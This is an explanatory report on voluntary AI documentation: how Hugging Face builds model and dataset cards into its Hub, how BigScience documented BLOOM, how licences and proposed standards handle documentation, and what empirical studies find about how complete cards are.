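# Hugging Face, the open-source community and voluntary model cards

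## What model cards are and how Hugging Face builds them into its platform

Hugging Face runs the largest public website for sharing AI models, known as the Hub, which also hosts datasets and small demonstration programs. Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded the company in 2016, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the Hub has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026.

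A model on the Hub is mostly a file of numbers, the parameters that training produced. Someone who downloads the file can run the model but cannot tell from the numbers what data it was trained on, which languages it handles or where it fails. This information usually goes in a model card, a short document published with the model that describes its intended uses, limits, training, evaluation results and ethical considerations.

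Model cards originated at Google, where Mitchell and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* so that people choosing between models could compare those models on fairness as well as the usual measures of performance. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine proposed sections. A card opens with model details and intended use, followed by factors and the metrics chosen to measure performance. Two sections then describe the data used for evaluation and for training. The last three are quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and a section for caveats and recommendations. Some of this is record-keeping, such as the version, release date, licence and contact address that go under model details (*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, 2022).

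The factors section of a model card lists conditions that might change how well the model works, such as the age of the people in a photograph or the lighting. The quantitative analyses section then gives results separately for each factor, because an overall average can hide differences between groups. Mitchell and colleagues supplied a finished card for a smile detector. A detector of that kind could be right about 95% of faces overall, but 98% of the faces in one group and only 80% in another, if the second group made up a sixth of the test photographs.

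Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools* describes two forerunners of model cards, both for documenting data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of the datasheet from the electronics industry. A datasheet for a dataset records why and how someone made it, what it contains and how others should use it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement describes the dataset in enough detail for a developer to judge how far results will apply to other speakers and settings, and what biases a system built on it might show.

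### Four ways to get documentation

None of these proposals included a way to make developers comply. There are roughly four ways to get a developer to write a card, and they differ in who can insist on it.

The weakest kind of documentation requirement is a norm, a shared expectation backed by habit, reputation and platform design. One person Hugging Face surveyed in 2022, quoted in the study's *Appendix*, said of model cards, "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model." A developer who ignores the norm loses only some readers.

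A contract term has more force, though only between the parties. A hospital that buys a triage model can make a complete card a condition of payment. People who download a free model can't set such a condition, and the licence they accept usually puts conditions on them rather than on the developer.

Developers can also sign up to a voluntary standard, a written specification that outsiders can check them against. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), for example, recommends that a model card cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations ("SHOULD"), but requires the card to carry an open licence ("MUST"), which sets the terms on which others may copy it.

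Finally, a legislature can require developers to disclose information and penalize those who don't. The European Union's AI Act does this for some models.

*Building a model card*, a chapter of Hugging Face's own course, says the card is arguably as important as the model files. It also tells students that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and need not include every section. Instead of requiring cards, the company encourages them through the design of its site.

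### The README file and its metadata

Every model on the Hub has a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. If the folder contains a text file named README.md, the Hub displays it on the model's page as the model card. Programmers have long included a README file in their projects for visitors to read first, so a developer who follows this habit creates some sort of model card, perhaps without intending to.

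At the top of the file the author can add a block of metadata between two lines of three hyphens. The block is in YAML, a simple format of field names and values. The instructors' example is camembert-base, a French language model, whose card begins like this:

```
---
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
---
```

The Hub's software parses these lines and files the model under French, the MIT licence and the OSCAR dataset. A visitor who filters the catalogue by any of the three will find it. The licence also appears on the model's page, along with a link to the dataset if the Hub hosts it.

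Hugging Face's current documentation page, *Model Cards*, describes other fields that work in the same way. A task field sets the model's category and determines which trial widget visitors see on its page. In `base_model`, an author names the model theirs is derived from, and the Hub determines whether the new one is a fine-tuned version, an adapter (a small add-on), a compressed copy or a merger of several models. Visitors can then trace a model's descendants. Another field links an old version to its successor. Authors can also enter benchmark scores and their sources in a structured form, and the Hub shows the scores in a panel.

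By August 2026, many programming libraries wrote metadata into the card when a developer uploaded a model, and an editing form completed many fields automatically. Hugging Face had also introduced a simpler format for evaluation results and a field that links a model to storage areas on the site. The Hub used to assume that a model with a certain configuration file belonged to Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library. For repositories created after August 2024, it no longer does, so the author has to name the library.

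All of these rewards depend on the metadata. A model without a licence field is left out of searches filtered by licence, so fewer users will find it, but saying nothing about bias doesn't remove a model from any search. Even the warning that appears before some cards comes from a metadata tag, which marks the model as not suitable for all audiences. An author can therefore get all of these benefits and leave the rest of the card blank. Readers may still prefer a fuller card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 cards, reports that cards have a moderate effect on downloads.

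The written part also differs somewhat from the 2018 proposal. The course's outline has a section on how to use the model, with sample code, that was not among the original nine. It has no separate section for results by group, although authors are asked to describe the factors they measure.

### Dataset cards

Datasets on the Hub work the same way. The README file in a dataset's repository is its dataset card, Hugging Face's version of a datasheet, and a metadata block at the top lets users filter datasets by language, licence, size and task. The Hub automatically detects whether the files contain text, images, audio or another type of data, and the author can override the result.

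Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card* credits the idea to Mitchell's model cards. Angelina McMillan-Major and colleagues described in 2021 how they developed the template for the Hub, alongside a similar one for GEM, a benchmark for text generation. Hugging Face's guides differ slightly on how firmly they expect a card. *Create a dataset card* says each dataset "should have" one, while *Dataset Cards* says a README file "may" document the dataset. An older Hugging Face guide told authors to write "More Information Needed" in any field they could not complete, so a card can have every heading but very little information under them.

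### The 2022 Guidebook and its user study

In 2022 Hugging Face published the *Model Card Guidebook* to improve what people wrote in model cards. It was by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, who was the lead author of the original proposal. They hoped a single card could serve developers, students, policymakers and people affected by a model, but admitted this was difficult. The Guidebook consisted of a new template, an annotated copy explaining how to fill it in, a card creator tool for people who do not program, a survey of the documentation landscape and a user study.

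The landscape survey covered 16 documentation tools: seven for data, four for models and methods, and five for whole systems. The team also looked at what was already on the Hub, which then held 101,041 models. Most downloads came from the top 200. The team drafted a standard structure from the sections that recurred in the cards of popular models and from the card for the BLOOM language model.

They then tried the structure on eight people, listed in the Guidebook as two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer for technology and regulatory affairs, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetisation lead, a policy manager who also did AI research, and a research intern. Each ranked the sections of a card, first as a reader deciding where to look and then as an author deciding what to write first and what was easiest to write. They also compared three formats. Most liked the ordinary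 card for distilgpt2, a small language model, and found it concise and readable. Most found a fully interactive card overwhelming. A semi-interactive card that Ozoani designed did somewhat better, though several people still thought it was too much.

The main result of Hugging Face's *User Studies* is that the "Bias, Risks and Limitations" section came second both in the order people read a model card and in the order they write one. It was also among the hardest sections to write.

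A survey of eight people picked by the team cannot settle a ranking. Respondents also mostly said they would write the sections in the order the survey listed them, and their reading order was close to the list too, so the second-place result may largely reflect the questionnaire's order. The finding about difficulty is more reliable because respondents ranked a section near the top of the list near the bottom for ease.

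This is also to be expected, because an author can copy the training settings from a log but has to investigate a model's limits to describe them, and may not know how. The respondents' comments suggested that only developers could fill in the technical parts, while people who work on ethics were best placed to write the ethical ones. Most uploaders presumably don't have both kinds of people available. When asked what they disliked about cards, one respondent answered "writing them lol", and another named empty cards and missing licence information.

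### What default text adds

To give authors a starting point, the team collected the limitations and bias sections from existing cards (sections on risks were mostly absent), grouped them by type of model, and wrote templates using the wording that recurred in the more popular ones. The creator tool then offered authors the text for their type of model, or general text if they had not specified one. The team also used the templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models, a sensible place to begin given how concentrated downloads were.

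Hugging Face reports that the prompts increased the number of cards, but gives no figure. The increase is plausible, but the prompts may not have made the cards more informative. In a hypothetical example, a student uploads a small classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The first column below shows the card as the student might leave it, the second shows the same card with the template and its default text, and the third shows what the student could add by testing the model.

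| Part of the card | Bare card | Filled in by the template | Added after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Licence: MIT | Licence, language, task, base model and dataset | No change |
| Description | "Sorts film reviews" | "An English text classifier, fine-tuned from DistilBERT" | No change |
| Uses | Blank | "More information needed" | "Film reviews only. Do not use it on customer complaints" |
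| Bias, risks and limitations | Blank | "Language models can reproduce stereotypes from their training text" | "Took 38 of 60 sarcastic bad reviews for good ones" |
| Evaluation | Blank | "More information needed" | "91% right on unseen film reviews, 74% on restaurant reviews" |

The template has made the metadata much better, so people can now find the model and see where it came from. But the sentence about stereotypes depends only on the type of model, and would be the same for a classifier of legal letters or job applications. A reader who already knows the type learns nothing more about this model from it, though a newcomer might still benefit from the general warning.

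The default sentence can also mislead readers into thinking that someone looked into the question. A blank section makes it plain that nobody has written anything. Anyone who counts the cards with a section on bias will include cards that have only the default sentence.

The Guidebook team also wanted the prompts to lead people who already wrote cards to write more. This would add information if they replaced the default text with their own. Comparing cards with the default text would show how many authors changed it, but the Guidebook reports no such comparison.

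### Who sets the defaults

All of this depends on decisions that one company makes about its own website. Hugging Face chooses which fields have a filter, which questions the template includes and what text appears when an author has nothing to write. It could refuse to publish models without a licence, put models with test results first in searches, or stop maintaining the template. It can change a default whenever it likes, whereas changing a law takes a legislature and changing a contract takes the agreement of both parties. A changed default affects a very large number of authors.

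On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it planned to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Fox Business, citing Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, reported that about $11.9 billion of that would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to staff as retention awards. In 2025 the founders had turned down a $500 million investment that would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, because they wanted the platform to stay independent, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Huang said Delangue approached Nvidia about the 2026 deal.

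Huang has promised that the Hub will remain open to models from every builder, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. The announcement also mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation, but contains no commitment on model cards, templates or metadata. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. After the purchase, it would decide what information the Hub requests on model cards, including its own and its competitors'.

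Outside analysts have mostly worried about issues other than the model card templates. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) asks whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its products. It also quotes Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester, who expects Nvidia to learn which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press does. The investor Michael Monaghan argues that developers stay on the platform because it is neutral, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason not to interfere. That reason would protect the templates only to the extent that developers care about them.

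Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. In late October 2026, the US Justice Department was asking whether the sale would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and a means of hurting rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

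## How BigScience documented the BLOOM model

BigScience was an open research project that ran from May 2021 to July 2022. It produced BLOOM, a large language model, and ROOTS, the collection of text used to train it. Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers built the project around a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer.

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for BigScience and that hundreds of them contributed directly to its releases. Participants worked in 30 groups and included lawyers, linguists, philosophers and anthropologists as well as engineers. The model has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

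BigScience had the developers and ethics specialists needed for a full model card. It also had public funding and no product to sell. BLOOM is therefore close to a best case for voluntary documentation.

### The charter and the training data

The project's ethical charter lists five values worth pursuing for their own sake: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. It treats four others (accessibility, transparency, interdisciplinarity and multilingualism) as means to those ends. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reprints the charter and describes how members agreed on it by consensus. Specialists in ethics and law made the final revision. The drafters admitted that they could not predict every use of their work and referred readers to the licence and the model card.

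BigScience asked people to choose the sources for BLOOM's training data. Developers of language models often copy much of the web and filter it automatically instead, but then they usually can't say who wrote a given passage or where it came from, so they have little to put in a datasheet. Volunteers at events run with groups such as Masakhane and LatinX in AI helped BigScience list 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing. The team kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could trace each one, and asked some owners, including the newspaper Le Monde, for permission.

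The team still needed more text to train a model of BLOOM's size, so it took 38% of ROOTS from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. The finished corpus has 498 component datasets and 1.61 terabytes of text. BigScience released 223 of the components and held back the others because of their licences, privacy risks or agreements with the original holders, though researchers can apply for access to the full corpus. Each dataset has its own card, and *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) documents the corpus as a whole. Project members also built a tool for searching all of ROOTS, including the parts people cannot download. BigScience had a more ambitious plan for an international body through which data owners could govern the use of their data, but it was unfinished when training began.

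Developers can learn things from records like these that they can't learn from the model file. BLOOM covers 46 languages, but Le Scao and colleagues list 485 gigabytes of English and only 170 kilobytes of Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. The Chitumbuka text is about as long as a novella, so a developer planning a chatbot in that language can see that BLOOM is a poor choice.

### The BLOOM model card

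The card that BigScience (2022) published with BLOOM has 28 named authors, starting with Margaret Mitchell. It covers the hardware, software and training data in detail and lists groups the model might affect even if they never use it, such as people whose writing is in the training data.

The card separates misuse from out-of-scope use. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as spam, harassment or surveillance without consent. Out-of-scope uses may be well meant, but the model isn't reliable enough for them. They include work in medicine, law, politics and finance; scoring people for jobs, education or credit; and any task where the answer has to be correct.

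The evaluation section is much weaker. BigScience removed most of the results because they were wrong and had been published without its evaluation group's approval. In August 2026, four years later, the card still carried a notice that the team was fixing them. The only task scores left were for writing Python code. The card lists language, subject area and demographic characteristics as factors likely to change how well BLOOM works, but it doesn't break down results by any of them and only links to raw files elsewhere. The entries for carbon emissions and electricity were still marked "Forthcoming", although Sasha Luccioni, one of the card's authors, had published an estimate with two colleagues in 2022.

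The risks listed in the model card are mostly generic too. BLOOM may contain stereotypes, reveal personal information or present false statements as fact, as was true of other large language models in 2022. The default text in Hugging Face's later template is also generic.

BigScience documented what its members already knew from building BLOOM better than what they had to find out by testing it. The model card is dated July 2022, the month the project ended, and presumably no one was responsible for updating it after that.

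### The licence

BLOOM's licence, dated May 2022, was one of the first OpenRAIL licences. Such a licence lets anyone use and share a model, but forbids listed harmful uses and passes those limits on to later users. BLOOM's has 13 restrictions. Among other things, users may not harass people, provide medical advice, predict whether someone will commit a crime, or publish the model's text without making clear that a machine wrote it. In an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, project members explain that they based the restrictions partly on the prohibited uses in the model card.

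The two lists only partly overlap, however. Suppose an investment firm uses BLOOM to summarize company accounts and tells readers that a machine wrote the summaries. The card puts this out of scope, both as financial work and as a summary that has to be reliable, but the licence doesn't clearly forbid it.

### How the three documents support one another

Pistilli and three colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face and helped write the BLOOM card, argue that charter, licence and card work best together. In their scheme, ethics deals with how people ought to use a technology, law with how they shall use it, and technical documentation with how they can use it. A charter states values, a licence turns some of them into obligations, and a card describes what the model can do and what running it requires. A limit recorded in the card may also lead the drafters to forbid a use in the licence or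 reconsider a value in the charter.

They trace reproducibility through all three documents. The charter commits BigScience to research that others can repeat. The licence gives people permission to copy, study and modify the model, and the card lists what they would need, including 384 A100 graphics processors, specific software versions and the training logs.

The documents remove the legal and informational obstacles to reproducing BLOOM, but few people could do it in practice. They would need BigScience's approval to see the 275 datasets it did not release, and they would still have to pay for computing, an estimated $2 million to $5 million according to the model card.

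Pistilli and colleagues concede that a charter alone "cannot be enforced straightforwardly" and needs a document such as a licence to give it force. The same is true of a model card. In BLOOM's card, BigScience recommends that anyone who fine-tunes the model publish an updated card, but the licence does not require this. A developer could fine-tune BLOOM, obey all 13 restrictions in the licence and publish the result without describing it.

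### BigCode's documentation clause

BigCode, a later open project that built the code-writing model StarCoder, put that recommendation into its licence, the BigCode OpenRAIL-M. Paragraph 5.2(b) requires anyone who shares the model to keep its "Explanatory Documentation". Anyone who shares a modified version must also add documentation "of the same or better quality" that describes the changes.

The licence defines explanatory documentation as model cards, data cards or anything similar, so a technical paper would also count. BigCode explains in its FAQ that the new documentation must cover at least the same characteristics as the original and be about as accurate. If StarCoder's card reports test results and a fine-tuned version's documentation has "More Information Needed" in their place, whoever fine-tuned it has probably broken the contract. The duty also applies to companies that offer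 a modified model only as an online service.

This makes the documentation norm a contract term that binds anyone who publishes their own version. The clause doesn't require the first developer to write a good card, though, and a poor original sets a low standard for every later version.

The duty may also weaken as people pass the model on. Paragraph 5.1 lets a developer share a modified StarCoder under a different licence, as long as that licence includes the use restrictions or similar ones. The new licence does not have to repeat the documentation clause, so someone who builds on the modified version might not have to provide a model card.

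The larger doubt is about enforcement. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which discusses BigScience's earlier licence, argues that restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because the licensor always could, and it leaves the decision to act to the licensor. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) criticizes the same licence for making users write "enforceable" restrictions into their own agreements without specifying who could enforce them. BigCode acknowledges that StarCoder has no built-in way to cut off a user who has downloaded it. The research group EleutherAI describes enforcement of software licences in research settings as "extremely rare", mainly because most of those licences are permissive and most users comply. Pistilli and colleagues add that the consequences of a breach vary between countries and that the case law is still developing.

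A volunteer project has little reason to sue a stranger over a sparse model card. But a missing card is much easier to spot than a forbidden use, which usually happens in private. BigCode or Hugging Face could check the models on the Hub that are listed as derived from StarCoder and ask their developers for any missing cards, without going to court.

### Stanford's 2023 scoring

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act, which included duties for providers of foundation models, broadly trained models that can be adapted to many tasks. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) tested ten providers against the draft. The Stanford team found 22 requirements and kept the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information, which covered data, computing, the model itself and its deployment. Two researchers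 independently scored each provider from 0 to 4 on each requirement. Their scores agreed fairly closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the whole team settled the differences.

BLOOM came first with 36 points out of 48. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX was second with 29, according to The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act*. At the other end, Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported that Anthropic scored 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha 5. BigScience had published most of its documentation about a year before Parliament adopted these requirements, so the law can't have prompted it.

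BLOOM scored zero on only one requirement, disclosing the EU member states where the model was on the market, as Greenberg noted in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* This accounted for four of the 12 points it lost. The zero probably reflects how BigScience released the model more than secrecy, since anyone in any country could download it. Under the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, a sentence naming the permitted countries might have earned two points.

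BLOOM lost at least one more point on risks, because no provider explained why it could not reduce the remaining risks. OpenAI also scored higher than BLOOM on some requirements. Adding up the higher of their two scores on each requirement gives 42, six more than BLOOM's total, and only two of those six points come from the question about member states.

The scores are a rough guide to how much a provider disclosed, and a weaker guide to how useful the disclosure was, because the rubric gives a point for a list of risks whether it is generic or based on tests. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that they left out some of the most demanding requirements, so the scores make compliance look easier than it would be. They graded providers against a draft that changed before it became law.

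Scores of this kind also depend on where the graders look. EleutherAI objected when a later Stanford index marked down BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, for not disclosing who owned the computers used. The information was in a paper linked from the model's documentation. The critics, who had ties to the project, rescored BLOOMZ at 85%. They are right that the paper disclosed the owner, but someone reading only the model card would have missed it too.

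### How typical BLOOM is

A small group can produce some of the same documentation as BigScience did with a thousand volunteers. EleutherAI was much smaller, and its GPT-NeoX scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing. Choosing sources with the help of fluent speakers, or testing a model in 46 languages, takes far more people, and even BigScience's model card didn't report test results for 46 languages.

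Large companies have the staff to document their models thoroughly but often lack the motive. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies selling access to a model may see details of its training data as a competitive advantage or a legal liability. Someone uploading a model as a hobby has less to hide but rarely has a lawyer or an ethicist to help. Because BigScience had both the staff and the wish to disclose, its card is good evidence of what developers can do voluntarily, but not of what most will do.

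Later fully open projects have kept up the practice, though the best-known ones come from similar institutions. Swiss public universities released the multilingual model Apertus in September 2025, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 that November. Both models have cards on the Hub, and both teams published their code and either their training data or the means to reconstruct it.

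## How complete voluntary cards are, and the case for requiring them

Most people who upload models to the Hub have far fewer resources than BigScience had. Since 2022, several research groups have counted how many of these models have cards and examined what the cards contain. Their estimates of the share of cards that discuss limits, bias or risks range from 2% to 75%, depending largely on which models they chose and what they counted.

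### Most models lacked a card, but most downloads had one

*What's documented in AI?* found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the Hub in October 2022 (42.8%) had a card, and that those models received 90.5% of all downloads. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) counted only cards with some text and found a similar share, 39.6% of the 55,280 models on the Hub in July 2022.

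A minority of models can have nine downloads in ten because downloads are so concentrated. Here is a made-up site with 100 models:

| | Models | Downloads per model | Total downloads | Models with a card | Downloads of models with a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 10 | 900 | 9,000 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Obscure | 90 | 10 | 900 | 30 | 300 |
| All | 100 | | 9,900 | 40 | 9,300 |

Only 40% of these models have a card, but those that do account for 94% of downloads. Someone choosing a well-known model will nearly always find a card, but someone who needs the only model for a small language may well find none.

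Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498 (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Among less popular models, more cards may not mean more information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models, reports that as developers fine-tune one model from another, the cards become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

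### What the cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* searched all 32,111 cards from 2022 for keywords and found a training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4%, an evaluation section in 15.4% and a section on environmental impact in 2.0%. Software wrote most of the environmental sections; about 85% matched the standard text of two automatic model-building tools. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models more often had sections on limitations (39%) and evaluation (47%). Even so, cards with test results tended to give overall averages rather than separate results for each group.

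For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 50 cards from popular Hugging Face models by hand, along with 82 documents from GitHub and from companies, and asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias. On average, the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards, so calling a README file a "model card" seems to have achieved little by itself. However, the researchers mostly ignored linked papers, and 44% of the Hugging Face cards simply said that the model implemented one.

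A card could get a "yes" on their list and still give very little information. One described its model as a Dutch language model without saying whether it suited news, reviews or social media. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people and bags in images, gave developers a warning they could act on, that the model might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

Headings are an even poorer guide to what a card contains. In a random sample of 378 cards, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that 52.4% had a heading for intended use. But 31% of all the cards had nothing under that heading, so only about 21% had any text on the subject. Just one card had a section on ethical considerations.

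More recent studies find that cards say much more about safety, though not always in depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The researchers chose a variety of models but don't explain how, so these percentages may not hold for the Hub as a whole.

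Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, used a much stricter standard. They drew up 43 ethical requirements, mostly from published AI guidelines, and checked ten cards against them. Together, five cards that earlier studies had praised met 13 requirements, and five cards for trending models met 11. Some requirements, such as explaining how the developer handles liability claims, would be a lot to ask of a student. But the ten cards also contained almost nothing about how developers had looked for bias, a much more ordinary expectation.

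*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,909 models and found that the median card had 451 words among the most downloaded 10% and 234 among the bottom 80%. It also reviewed 18 popular cards in more detail. A keyword check found mentions of intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them. With so few cards, the true share for popular models could be from about 41% to 87%. It is probably towards the lower end of that range, because the 18 cards were unusually long, with a median of more than 1,000 words.

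For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to compile a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The software found training datasets for 39.4% of the models, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

| Study | Models or cards | How the researchers checked | What they found |
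|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 50 popular, 2022 | A person answered set questions | Ethics or bias: 2% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,111, every model with a card, 2022 | Keyword search for sections | Limitations: 17.4% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Software extracted fields | Limitations: 16.7% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of varied types, 2025 | Graded by depth | Safety evaluation: about 65% |
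| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular, 2026 | Keyword check | Use, limits, risk or misuse: 67% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, 2026 | Keyword search for safety terms | Safety content: 75.2% |

### Why the figures differ

The studies' results differ partly because some looked at more popular models than others. The two studies that went well beyond popular models both found limitations described in about 17% of cards, while the studies from 2025 and 2026 that looked at smaller or more popular groups found them in a much larger share. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) also reports that more popular models have more complete cards.

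However, Chae and colleagues found no relationship between downloads and the amount of safety language within the top 500. The amount depended on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. These results are compatible because all 500 models are popular and the remaining differences come from each company's habits.

The choice of question matters at least as much. In 2022, 39% of the top 100 cards had a limitations section, but only one of the 50 cards Bhat and colleagues examined discussed ethics or bias, even though both groups of models were popular. A limitations section can consist of a technical fact, such as the longest text the model accepts, with no mention of whom the model might harm.

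Keyword searches also count stock phrases, so a card that says only that the model "may generate harmful content" is counted as mentioning safety. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of such warnings and describe no testing. The default sentences in Hugging Face's template would raise these counts too.

Software can also undercount what cards contain. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different section names, so a program looking for a fixed heading will miss a lot of it. The program that Erfan and colleagues used didn't find a statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although people who read cards find many. Its 16.7% figure for limitations is therefore probably too low.

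Popular models now nearly always have cards, and most of those cards include some information about risk, but far fewer cover what the developer tested and where the model failed.

### Dataset cards

Dataset cards follow the same pattern. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, counted 24,065 datasets on the Hub in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty. Only 30.9% of datasets had a card with text, and those datasets received 95.0% of downloads.

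Hugging Face suggests five sections for a dataset card. Among cards with text, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the words.

In their sample of 321 dataset cards from 2022, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that only 18% identified who had produced the source data and 12% who had labelled it. Card writers had usually kept the template's headings, but more than half of its 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of the cards.

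Metadata is patchy as well. Of the 554,300 datasets in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 12.9% list a task and 10.2% a language, so filtering the Hub by either one misses most datasets. Hugging Face automatically generates some metadata in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires for dataset submissions. But *CroissantMiner* (2026) points out that platforms can infer only the structure of the files, so a person still has to explain how they collected the data and what biases it has.

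### Whether better cards pay off

If a good card brought in more users, developers would have a reason to write one without a law requiring it. *What's documented in AI?* tested whether it does in November 2022. The study picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards went up with those of 92 similar models whose cards it didn't change.

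The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models.

The team suggests that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell in the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The gap between the batches is at least as likely to be chance. Averaged over all 42 models, the increase is about 12%, nearly all of it from the smaller batch.

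The trial is some evidence that a card can attract users to a model that already has an audience, but it can't show which part of the card attracted them. Sample code may account for the whole effect, and a frank list of failures might even put people off. The trial also doesn't show whether developers would write better cards if they expected more downloads, since an outsider wrote all the cards. Wu and colleagues' findings don't settle the matter, because well-staffed companies tend to produce both popular models and long cards.

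Prompting developers while they work may be more effective than rewarding them afterwards. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write code. It shows the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each and warns about empty ones before the author exports the card. In a trial with 16 people, three of the eight who had the tool wrote something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the eight without it did. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck, because if the same three people would have written about ethics without the tool, there was still a one in ten chance that all three would be assigned to the DocML group.

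### What Hugging Face and its staff asked Washington for

In June 2023, Hugging Face told the US government that documentation is necessary but insufficient, and supported minimum content for model cards. It was responding to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy and was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable. A minimum would deal with the empty headings and missing sections that researchers keep finding, but not with vague text under the headings.

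Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, went further in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. One of Mitchell's proposals was "Requiring documentation and disclosure". Developers had by then had almost six years to adopt model cards voluntarily. The testimony may not have reflected company policy, however, and Hugging Face's own later submissions had a different emphasis.

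In 2024 NTIA asked whether the government should do anything about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Hugging Face defended their release. In March 2025 the company answered a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. Its three main recommendations were to support open source and open science, to favour efficient and reliable models, and to make AI secure through open, traceable and transparent systems. Although the company still supported transparency, a legal duty to write model cards was not among them.

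In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early versions of AI standards. One of them covers the documentation of datasets and models. NIST takes public comments on a draft and then passes it to private standards bodies, which can turn it into a full standard by consensus. Even a finished documentation standard would be voluntary.

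A standard could still change what developers do. It would give them one list of contents in place of the hundreds of section names they now use. Buyers could require it in their contracts, though that wouldn't affect models given away free, and a legislature could refer to it later.

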